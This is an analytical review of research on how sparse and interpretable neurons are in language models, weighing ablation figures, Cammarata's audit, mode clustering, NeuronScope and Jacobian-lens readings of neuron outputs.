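The 92.2% excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues did not ablate. Park and colleagues found that shared experts matter more per neuron than routed ones. They pruned eight MoE models with between 1 billion and 400 billion parameters to find how few neurons each could use and still keep 95% of its average score on five benchmarks. Models with a shared expert did better when the researchers left it unpruned. Two large Qwen3.5 models then needed fewer than 2% of the selected routed neurons to meet the 95% threshold. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, that is about 164 neurons per layer, a sixth of a single expert.

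In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai recalculated Goodfire's figure with the shared expert included. The share of neurons kept more than doubles, although the ablation and its cost are exactly the same. Letting shared and routed neurons compete in one ranking, at the same 2.9% rise in loss, gives a third figure. The numbers per layer follow from the model's dimensions, if the shared expert has 512 neurons like the others:

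| Neurons counted | Kept per layer | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed only | 320 | 4,096 | 7.8% |
| Routed, plus an untouched shared expert | 832 | 4,608 | 18% |
| Routed and shared, ranked together | about 550 | 4,608 | 12% |

The last row is the fairest estimate of how many neurons the model needs, because it takes the shared expert into account without keeping all of it by default. This result weakens Goodfire's claim but doesn't overturn it, since the model can still do without 88% of the neurons that run on each token for the same rise in loss.

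### A falling share and a rising count

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. To find out whether they hold more widely, inneratom-ai applied the same limit of 2.9% to 17 dense and six MoE models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four dense families, the share of neurons that a model needs falls with size, while the number rises:

| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Growth in neurons kept |
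|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Both trends can hold because larger models have so many more neurons in total. For the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the sums are

`37,000 × 37.9% ≈ 14,000`

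`1,330,000 × 21.5% ≈ 286,000`

The total number of neurons grows 36-fold while the share needed on each token falls to 57% of its original value, so the number needed grows about 20-fold. In every model family, this number grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Factors other than size also matter, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

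The limit becomes stricter as models improve, because a 2.9% rise in loss is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0 but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. This probably explains little of the trend. In the pruning experiment from *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, allowing a rise almost seven times as large reduced the share of neurons kept only from 50% to 30%, far less than a twentyfold difference.

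The share of neurons a model needs on each token matters most for claims that neurons are selective. If a model keeps 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is kept on 21.5% of tokens. A neuron needed that often is unlikely to respond only to a narrow topic. A lower share leaves more room for specialised neurons and lets engineers skip more of the computation. The trend in this share with model size favours Goodfire.

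The count matters for anyone who wants to explain a whole prediction, because no one could read descriptions of all 286,000 neurons active on a single token, even if every description were perfect. The 200-node circuit for subject-verb agreement avoids this problem because it explains much less. OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model, similar in size to the Llama model in that experiment, needs 105,000 neurons to predict one token of ordinary text. By this measure, the trend goes against the idea that larger models are easier to understand.

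### Whether the router makes neurons look selective

The average expert neuron in Goodfire's model is kept on far fewer tokens than a neuron in a dense model. It can be active only when the router chooses its expert, which happens on 8/256 of tokens on average, and it is kept on an average of 7.8% of those. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.24% of all tokens, or about one in 410.

Much of that selectivity could come from the router. If a router sent only numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert would have its strongest activations on numbers, even a neuron that would respond to almost any token it received. To test this, inneratom-ai measured how many distinct tokens a neuron's strongest activations fell on. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. inneratom-ai then replaced the router's groups with groups made by k-means,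 a standard clustering algorithm. In two MoE models, the neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens beforehand.

The selectivity is still real. In normal use, an expert neuron runs only on the tokens routed to its expert, so a description of its behaviour can leave out the others. But that description depends on the router's choice, which also needs an explanation, and the result may not hold for neurons in dense models.

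The test does not yet cover Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where inneratom-ai reports that the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. More generally, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a tension between studies of how experts specialise in subject areas and studies that link routing to a token's identity and the geometry of its vector. If routing in Goodfire's model follows something broader than token identity, k-means might reproduce less of the effect.

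### Do gates and routers cause sparsity?

One reason to expect gates to help is that multiplying two varying numbers tends to produce many small results and a few very large ones. For example, if a neuron's gate factor is 3 and its up value is 2, its activation is 6. If both are a third as large, the activation is a ninth as large. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the products tolerated more pruning than either the gate factors or the up values alone.

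But gates aren't necessary for sparsity. Park and colleagues cite earlier work that found over 90% sparsity in the MLPs of OPT, a family of language models that use plain ReLU. In the partially gated model described above, the exact zeros came from the neurons without gates.

The evidence on routing is mixed. When all active neurons are ranked together, Goodfire's model needs about 22,000 neurons per token across its 40 layers, fewer than the 31,000 needed by the smallest dense Qwen3 model, which has only 0.6 billion parameters. The router does much of the selection by picking 8 of 256 experts, and the model learned during training to work without the others. But the two models also differ in generation and training data, so routing may not explain the whole gap.

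In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), Herbst, Lee and Wermter tested how well small sets of neurons could identify properties of the text. They found that neurons in MoE experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widened as routing became sparser. Cammarata, however, thinks the neurons in dense and MoE models are roughly equally understandable.

But routing doesn't guarantee sparsity inside each expert. Granite-1B-A400M, the smallest MoE model that Park and colleagues tested, could lose only 26.5% of its active neurons before its benchmark score fell below their limit. Llama 4 Maverick, the largest, could lose 90.8%, even though its router sends each token to just one large expert instead of several small ones. Szatkowski and colleagues concluded that experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B reach sparsity comparable to that of dense models. Size seems to affect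 sparsity within an expert at least as much as routing does. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in their gates or routers, at the same rise in loss.

### What a 2.9% rise can hide

Zeroing the weak neurons raises the loss by 2.9%, which is small compared with the damage from ablating neurons at random but not by the standards of model development. Shazeer's switch to SwiGLU lowered the loss (reported as log-perplexity) by only 2.4%.

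An average can also hide a severe failure on a few tokens. If a model's loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise adds an average of 0.058 per token. Spread evenly, this makes each correct token about 6% less likely, which few users would notice. If the whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, it would add 5.8 to the loss on each of those tokens, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. Those could be the tokens where the model takes a step in a proof or recalls an unusual fact.

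In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) show that two interventions can raise a model's loss equally but damage different abilities. They first removed only the negative values entering the activation function in certain neurons from a small group that helps the model tell similar inputs apart. Perplexity rose substantially, and the model did much worse on grammar tests. They then did the same to a much larger number of other neurons, chosen to raise perplexity by the same amount. Grammar remained largely intact, but performance on other benchmarks suffered more than in the first intervention. The experiment also confirms that negative inputs to the activation function are useful to the model, as the double-negative activations in Goodfire's model suggest.

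Pruning by strength is likely to harm reasoning. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (ICML 2026) reports that sparse activations cause a model's internal representations to drift and its reasoning to deteriorate. Adding a small set of learned activations, identical for every input, restored performance. This suggests that part of the damage occurs because pruning, like other zero ablation, removes constants that later layers depend on. A model might therefore need fewer neurons than these experiments indicate if the rest were held at their averages instead of zero.

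Critical sparsity varies between benchmarks. Szatkowski and colleagues measured it in LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words over several steps. It ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, to 83% on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, pruning tended to make answers longer, and scores on a test of general knowledge fell partly because the answers exceeded the length limit. Measuring average loss on existing text would not reveal this problem, because the model doesn't generate its own answers.

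The choice of text matters even more if the goal is to catch rare or dangerous behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to Goodfire that mechanistic interpretability set out to explain what models do in unexpected situations, including problems nobody has seen yet. A sample of ordinary text contains few such situations, so the 92.2% could include neurons that matter only there, with almost no effect on the average. Repeating the ablation on prompts that elicit the behaviour of interest, and reporting the worst-affected tokens alongside the mean, would show whether it includes such neurons.

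## Whether one neuron has one job

Researchers can know that a neuron is necessary for a model's output on some token without knowing what the neuron does. To find out, they collect texts on which it fires, meaning that its activation is strongly positive or strongly negative, and look for what those texts have in common. A short description can replace thousands of examples if the texts share one feature, but if they share several unrelated ones, even a small circuit that contains the neuron will be hard to interpret.

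### Two low scores from 2023

Early attempts to do this for language models went badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater tried to work out what each sampled neuron in a one-layer model responded to, and scored the result from 0 to 14 using a rubric. The median neuron scored 0, which according to Cammarata means that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At least half the sampled neurons therefore scored 0, but some of the others may have been clear. The result is compatible with Anthropic's earlier work on the softmax linear unit, in which 35% of ordinary neurons looked clear.

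OpenAI's study of the same year, which Cammarata started, used a language model instead of a person to describe neurons. The researchers showed GPT-4 how a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 responded to various texts, and GPT-4 wrote a description of the pattern. They then tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable.

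A neuron may score low in such a test because it has no describable function, because GPT-4 missed its function, or because the description is right but too vague to turn into predictions. The 1.7% figure therefore depends on both GPT-2's neurons and the tools of 2023.

### Cammarata's audit

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata gives far higher figures for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. He and his colleagues estimate from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many also have minor offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and the team can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%.

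They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on a single scale. *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, points out that the two studies used different models, tools and criteria. OpenAI's researchers asked whether a description predicted activations, while Cammarata's figure is a judgement about whether a pole's activations serve one purpose. A neuron that fires on sarcastic remarks could have a single job and still be very hard to predict.

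The audit also counts poles, not neurons, so "90% of neurons have one job" overstates the result. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and each of those neurons would still have two jobs in total. This matters little when reading a circuit, because the sign of the activation shows which pole is active.

### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

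Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it starts responding to new things that resemble something it already responds to. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

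Superposition and recursive generalization differ in how they explain which concepts share a neuron. According to Cammarata, superposition implies that a network could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so we can learn almost nothing about why certain concepts share a neuron by looking at them. Under recursive generalization, each concept is added to a neuron for a reason. The toy example from *Towards Monosemanticity* fits both views. A neuron that fires for two of four situations lowers the loss equally whichever two it covers, so the example explains why training would produce a mixture but not which situations it would combine. However, if two of the situations share a cue in the text, one neuron can detect both more easily, and training may favour that pair.

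The weakness of the idea is that a long enough chain can connect almost anything. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, another Chinese report on the essay, gives the example of a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers. Its responses extend by colour to other yellow things, by shape to round objects, and by setting to dogs in flower fields, until it responds to green broccoli. Each step sounds reasonable, but someone could probably link flowers to something unrelated in four steps too.

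Cammarata's better evidence is therefore the order in which a neuron acquires its responses. He says it has become easier to watch neurons grow over training, and the pattern has held up everywhere he has looked. If a neuron responds first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", the chain is more than a story made up afterwards. As a control, researchers could also shuffle responses between neurons and check whether people find equally convincing chains in the shuffled lists.

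Even with a good explanation of the chain, someone reading a circuit can't tell from the "iy" neuron's label whether the model is processing a spelling or a phrase about home repairs. Cammarata considers this much less worrying than arbitrary mixing because researchers can study such a neuron directly, without first training a second network to separate its meanings. That seems right, but they still have to identify which meaning applies in a given text.

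### How the count depends on the cut-off

Cammarata acknowledges in a note that the share of neurons with one job depends on several choices, and that a large one is how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron in his examples fires most strongly on Donald Trump, but also fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to Trump. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Each neuron has one job if only strong activations count. If weak ones count too, a strict judge could say the Titanic neuron has three jobs, while a lenient judge would still see a single theme.

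The type of cut-off matters as well as its level. Suppose two neurons both reach a maximum activation of 10, but the 97th percentile is 0.5 for the first and 6 for the second. A cut-off at the 97th percentile would include activations as low as 5% of the first neuron's maximum, but only those above 60% of the second's. A cut-off at half the maximum would be 5 for both neurons, but would include many more texts for the second. Cammarata is wary of standardising either type across all neurons, because he thinks the ranges a neuron has learned are informative in themselves.

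Whether a neuron has one job also depends on how jobs are counted. A neuron that fires on closely related idioms in two languages has one job if we classify them by meaning, but two if we classify them by language. The tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

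Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations in small samples and judged that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker property than having one job, since a neuron with two related jobs would also qualify. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but included one because early reviewers felt they had no reference point without it. The percentage is difficult for other researchers to reproduce because it depends on case-by-case judgement. A more systematic method would make the claim easier to test.

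### From firings to modes

Tigges and colleagues try to reduce the role of judgement by examining a neuron's place in the computation before comparing the meanings of the texts. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model from the ablation experiment. Their analysis has five main steps:

1. Collect cases in which the neuron fires strongly.
2. For each case, trace which upstream neurons drove its activation and which downstream neurons used its output. The neuron and these connections form a subcircuit.
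3. Work out what the neuron does in each subcircuit.
4. Cluster similar subcircuits into groups, called modes.
5. Compare the results with those for random directions.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the clustering can work. Suppose three upstream neurons, A, B and C, supply these shares of a neuron's activation on three texts:

| Text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guide to Denver | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
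| A report on skiing in Aspen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A tornado warning | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first two rows have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the first and third have a similarity of 0.06. A clustering algorithm would put the first two firings in one mode and the third in another. A full comparison would also include the downstream neurons, so two texts with different triggers could still be similar if the model used the neuron's output in the same way. Tigges and colleagues describe a similar real neuron, which responds to Colorado but has a rare tornado mode.

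They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for the vast majority of their effect. When several modes matter, there are few enough for their methods to describe each one. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, with more than one meaning.

Modes are a better unit than lists of topics for explaining a circuit, because they describe how the model uses the neuron. If the same upstream neurons activate a neuron on texts about cooking and chemistry, and the same downstream neurons use it, the difference in subject may not matter. But clustering requires its own cut-off. A strict cut-off would separate Denver from Aspen, while a loose one could group both with the tornado. Errors in the attribution scores would also affect the groups.

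The random directions are meant to check whether the method finds tidy modes everywhere. A random direction combines many neurons in arbitrary proportions, so it shouldn't have a clear role of its own. If such directions had as few modes as real neurons, the small number would reflect the clustering more than the model. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are the atomic units of computation. That is a stronger claim than the one about modes, because a neuron can have a clear role while the model still computes partly through combinations of neurons.

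Weighting modes by their effect can also hide a rare one. If the tornado mode provides 1% of a neuron's total influence, the neuron counts as having one dominant mode, and "Colorado" summarises its average behaviour well. But that summary is wrong for a text about a tornado in Kansas. Rare cases like this concern testingthewaters.

### Testing the descriptions

A plausible description of a neuron still needs to be tested. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in ordinary language, then tested whether the descriptions could be used to predict, simulate and activate the neurons.

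The first test is detection, in which a judge model is given the description and predicts whether a passage will make the neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. This comparison is easy because random text is usually about something else. A description as crude as "American geography" would separate most passages about Colorado from recipes, computer code and football reports.

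Accuracy can also look much better in a balanced test than in practice. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in every 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 that fire the neuron, but it would also flag 4,995 of the others. The neuron would fire on fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

The model's router may make detection even easier because it has already sorted the tokens. In the two other models that inneratom-ai tested, such sorting accounted for much of the neurons' apparent selectivity. A description that captured only which tokens the router sends to an expert could therefore do well against random text without distinguishing one neuron in that expert from the other 511.

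Cammarata's team ran a harder test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, according to DeepTech深科技. Agents used existing descriptions of the neurons to write new texts that should activate each one, and near misses that had a similar meaning but shouldn't. For the descriptions that the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses. With equal numbers of both, that would be an accuracy of 82.5%. The descriptions contain more than a general topic, but about a quarter of the texts that should have strongly activated a neuron didn't. Some of those failures may be due to badly written texts rather than wrong descriptions.

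The second test is simulation. Here a model uses the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers measure how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these estimates can repair. Let `L(ablated)` be the loss without the neuron, `L(simulated)` the loss with its simulated activations, and `L(ceiling)` the loss after the largest repair possible in the test. The result can then be written as

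`recovery = (L(ablated) − L(simulated)) / (L(ablated) − L(ceiling))`

Tigges and colleagues report 73% recovery at high activations. This is a percentage of the repairable damage, which may be less than the total. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.100 and the best possible repair removes 0.080 of that, a simulation with 73% recovery removes about 0.058, or 58% of the total damage.

Simulation is harder than detection because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token. It also measures errors by their effect on the model's predictions, so a mistake that barely changes those predictions counts for little. But repairing one neuron at a time doesn't show what would happen if simulated activations replaced the real ones in thousands of neurons at once. Small errors in one layer would change the inputs to the next, and the errors could add up or partly cancel.

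In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. DeepTech describes a blind version from Cammarata's essay, in which one agent studies a neuron and writes the description, and a second agent writes new text from the description alone, without access to the neuron's weights or activations. In some of these experiments, the new text activated the neuron more strongly than every real example.

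This is the most impressive of the three results, because a vague description is unlikely to lead to a record activation. If a neuron responds to Colorado in particular, "American geography" gives the writer little guidance. Still, the test shows only that the description includes something that activates the neuron strongly. For the neuron with a rare tornado mode, a text full of references to Colorado might set a record even if the description never mentioned tornadoes. The near-miss test has the same limitation, since it also starts from the description. To find missing modes, researchers have to start from the neuron's actual activations and check how many of them the description covers.

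### Weak firings and other objections

All this evidence mainly concerns strong firings. The simulation result applies only to high activations, and the modes come from the firings that matter most to the model's computation. A critic could say the method leaves out the part of a neuron's behaviour most likely to be messy.

Tigges and colleagues reply that stronger firings matter more to the model and are also easier for them to describe precisely. Cammarata adds that lowering the cut-off mostly brings in related things, as with the Trump and Titanic neurons, and rarely turns a clear neuron into an arbitrary one. Experiments that ablate weak activations support the first reply, but only for average loss on ordinary text. The second reply rests mostly on examples, and a count of how many neurons become unclear as the cut-off falls would strengthen it.

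Goodfire made the claim, ran most of the tests and has a commercial interest in the result. Cammarata is an author of both the essay and the technical paper. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. However, Cammarata is arguing against a view that his own earlier research helped to establish. The technical paper also sets out three ways neurons could have proved intractable and tests each one.

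Work from outside Goodfire supports part of the claim. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once, but they measured something different from the audit. A comparison of 23 models by inneratom-ai covers activation sparsity, not descriptions. The most useful independent check would be to write descriptions for a random sample of neurons and test them against near misses.

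Other critics question how much the result would matter even if it is right. The news site newsroomamerica.com (2026) mentions three of them in its summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

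Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right. Researchers could know the main job of nine out of ten neurons and still be unable to explain a model's answer. They would also need to know how thousands of neurons combine, how attention moves information between them, and why the model learned this procedure rather than another. Cammarata accepts some of this. He says that people have taken his claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

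### NeuronScope's higher count

Some recent work still finds widespread polysemanticity. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, argue that a single description often fails because it tries to cover several unrelated patterns and becomes too vague. Their system uses a series of language model agents:

1. One agent reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, taken from chat conversations and web pages, and writes a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue.
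2. A second agent breaks the explanation into separate conditions.
3. A third groups conditions with similar meanings, using an embedding model, which turns text into vectors that are close together when the meanings are close.
4. A fourth rewrites the explanation of each group over several rounds, using feedback on how well it predicts the neuron's activations.

Liu and colleagues applied this to neurons from four layers in each of three models. The score is a correlation between predicted and real activations, and the ranges cover the four layers:

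| Model | Concepts per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Rewriting the descriptions raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 without changing the neurons or the number of concepts. This supports the suspicion that poor descriptions have made neurons look worse than they are. Still, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in activations.

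The number of concepts is less reliable than the scores. The initial explanation deliberately includes every plausible cue, and the rewriting stage can't merge or remove groups, so the system may count an irrelevant pattern as a concept and then try to improve its description. The count could also be too low, because the agents work from only the strongest examples in two collections of text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the quality and diversity of those examples. Shone and Dunlap write that researchers moved away from neurons partly because neuron descriptions changed with the dataset.

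The difference between models is harder to dismiss, because all three went through the same procedure. Llama has nearly twice as many neurons as Gemma, but also about twice as many concepts per neuron. If neurons simply became more specialised whenever a network had more of them, Llama would have fewer concepts per neuron than Gemma. Larger models also learn more, and these three had different training data, so the comparison doesn't refute Cammarata's view. But it suggests that his figure for Qwen3-32B may not apply to Llama, where Arora and colleagues found most of their circuits.

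The two sides, however, measure different things. Liu and colleagues count groups of conditions with different meanings. Tigges and colleagues count groups of subcircuits and treat similarity of meaning as a secondary question. Cammarata counts jobs and allows each to have related offshoots. The "iy" neuron could have two or three concepts by Liu and colleagues' method and one main job by Cammarata's. By Tigges and colleagues' method, its number of modes would depend on whether the spelling and the phrase activate it through the same upstream neurons, and on how the model then uses its activation.

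Applying both kinds of clustering to the same firings of the same neurons, with the same cut-off, would show how much of the disagreement is about definitions. If most of a neuron's NeuronScope concepts fell into a single mode, the model would be using one computation for texts that people categorize differently. If they fell into separate modes, the neuron would be polysemantic by Goodfire's own standard.

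Whether a neuron has one job may also depend on its effect, not just on what makes it fire. Different upstream neurons may well activate Llama's "John" neuron for the password cracker and for the Gospel author, but it promotes the same word in both cases.

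## What a neuron adds to the model's output

A neuron may activate on many kinds of text, but each time it adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. Researchers who look only at the texts that activate a neuron can therefore see a confusing mixture even when its effect on the model is simple.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) follows Geva and colleagues in describing the MLP as a key-value memory. A neuron's key is the input weights that determine how strongly it fires, and its value is the vector it adds to the residual stream. In a gated MLP, the gate and up vectors together act as the key.

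A neuron can respond to several subjects. Suppose a simplified residual stream has two coordinates, one for password cracking and one for the New Testament, and a neuron has the gate vector (1, 1) and the up vector (−1, −1). A text about password cracking, at (3, 0), gives a gate value of 3 and an up value of −3. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is 2.86 × −3, or about −8.6. A text about the Gospels, at (0, 3), gives the same activation. The neuron adds about −8.6w in both cases, so this vector gives later layers no information about which of the two subjects caused it.

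Llama's "John" neuron, neuron 2760 in layer 28, is a real example. The two subjects it fires on have little in common except the name, which the model needs to predict. Shone and Dunlap point out that the automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John". An analyst with only that description would miss what connects the two subjects.

The toy model in *Towards Monosemanticity* shows the opposite case. Its neuron fires in two situations that have different next tokens, so its single vector has to promote both tokens every time. Real neurons could also have one meaning for each pole. The last two rows of this table are invented:

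| Texts that fire the neuron | What it adds | Two unrelated concepts at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Password cracking, the fourth Gospel | "John" in both cases | No |
| Recipes (positive pole), trials (negative pole) | "salt" or "judge", depending on the sign | No |
| Recipes | "salt" and "judge" together | Yes |

The third kind of neuron is the hardest to interpret in a circuit, because neither the text nor the sign of the activation separates the two concepts. Researchers need a way to make output vectors readable before they can find out how common such neurons are.

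### Turning a vector into words

A lens is a tool that translates a model's internal vectors into tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation to the residual stream at some layer, then the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to convert the last layer's vector into logits. This gives the token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing (Hugging Face, *J-Space*).

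But the remaining layers do add something, and they may convert a vector into a form that the unembedding matrix can use. Suppose a neuron adds the vector (1, 0), and the logit for "Texas" equals the second coordinate. The logit lens gives "Texas" a score of 0. If a later layer adds 0.8 times the first coordinate to the second, the vector becomes (1, 0.8), and "Texas" gets a score of 0.8.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes such conversions into account. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. They measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t changes the final layer at the same position or a later one, t′:

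`J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)`

The expression being averaged is a Jacobian, a matrix containing the rate at which each final coordinate changes with each coordinate at layer ℓ. The average covers all pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one matrix per layer, and the lens reads a vector h as

`lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))`

where `W_U` is the unembedding matrix, `norm` is the final normalisation and softmax turns scores into probabilities. For a neuron's output vector, the scores before normalisation are `W_U J_ℓ w`. Reversing the sign of w reverses the ranking, so "John" should be near the bottom of the list for neuron 2760's w and near the top for −w.

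Averaging over a wide range of texts separates a vector's general meaning from its use in one prompt. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, strengthening a "Texas" vector might mainly promote "Austin", whereas on average it would more likely promote "Texas" itself. However, this typical effect may differ from what the neuron does in the prompt under study.

A single erratic gradient can also distort the average. Suppose a vector raises a token's score at a rate of 1 at nine positions, but the gradient at a tenth is −40. The average is (9 − 40) / 10 = −3.1, so the lens wrongly shows the vector suppressing a token it usually promotes. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a correction called the J++ lens. They cluster the activations at each layer, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights.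 In practice, these weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind RelP, in its backward passes and filters out spurious tokens.

Across the tests, the J++ lens was more reliable than the original at revealing the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning. The researchers who ran the tests present this result as preliminary. The new lens still has one matrix per layer, so other researchers can use it in place of the original without changing anything else. They can also use it to check existing readings of neurons.

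The LessWrong forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that, on one measure, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2. The J-lens ranked the right answer around 11,000th at the first of these layers and in single digits only at the last. Computing the average from 150 sequences of text instead of 30 gave almost the same result. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and much more capable models, so this failure doesn't refute their findings. But it does mean that researchers should check the lens on each new model before trusting what it shows about neurons.

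### How often a neuron adds two concepts

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret neurons' output vectors and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Their first finding is that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

This result and Cammarata's audit of what makes neurons fire can differ for the same neuron. A neuron that fires only on recipes but promotes both "salt" and "judge" would do well in an audit of inputs and badly in this audit of outputs. Circuits are easier to understand when it's clear both what makes a neuron fire and what it promotes, but the output matters more for predicting how the neuron affects the answer.

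The words "at once" make the finding narrower than a claim that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron with a different meaning for each pole never adds both at once. The percentage is also a share of cases, not of neurons, so a rare mixture in a neuron that usually has one effect would hardly change it.

If 1% of the roughly 105,000 neurons that OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model needs on each token made mixed contributions, there would be about 1,000 such contributions per token. Many would be too small to matter, and others might cancel out. At the same rate, a circuit of 200 neurons would have about two mixed contributions.

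As in Cammarata's audit, the count depends on what the judge considers unrelated. "John" and "password" look unrelated to someone who has never heard of the password cracker John the Ripper. Researchers can test the judge by mixing half the words from one neuron's reading with half from another's and seeing how often the judge notices. If the judge catches only half of these planted mixtures, an observed rate of 1% suggests a true rate of about 2%. The true rate could be large only if the judge missed nearly all mixtures, so the result probably holds despite reasonable disagreement about individual pairs.

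A more serious problem is that the J-lens shows what a neuron adds as a list of tokens, and one token can have several meanings. The token "spring", for example, can mean a season or a metal coil. If a neuron added both meanings, the lens might show only "spring", and the neuron would seem to add a single concept. Other tokens in the list, such as "summer" and "coil", could reveal the mixture, but only if they rank high enough for someone to see them.

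The "John" neuron has a milder version of this ambiguity. If the model only has to predict the next word, adding "John" serves the same purpose in both texts. If a later layer's computation depended on whether this John wrote a Gospel, the neuron's vector couldn't provide that information, so it would have to come from other parts of the residual stream. The simpler interpretation is plausible because the neuron is near the end of a 32-layer model, where few computations remain.

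Concepts that take several tokens to write cause the reverse problem. Gurnee and colleagues note that the basic lens has no separate entries for them, though they also describe extensions for phrases. A neuron that adds one such concept might appear as a few scattered word fragments, which a judge could mistake for two concepts or for none.

### Neurons with no readable output

A low rate of mixtures, where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output, doesn't show that most neurons are readable. Suppose researchers sample 1,000 cases and find one clear concept in 594, two unrelated concepts in 6, and nothing recognisable in 400. Mixtures make up only 0.6% of all cases, or 1% of the readable ones, but 40% of all cases remain unexplained.

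The J-lens always returns a list of tokens, so such neurons are easy to overlook. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and its residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. With so many more token directions than coordinates, even a random vector will have some tokens at the top of its ranking, and a person may find a theme in them.

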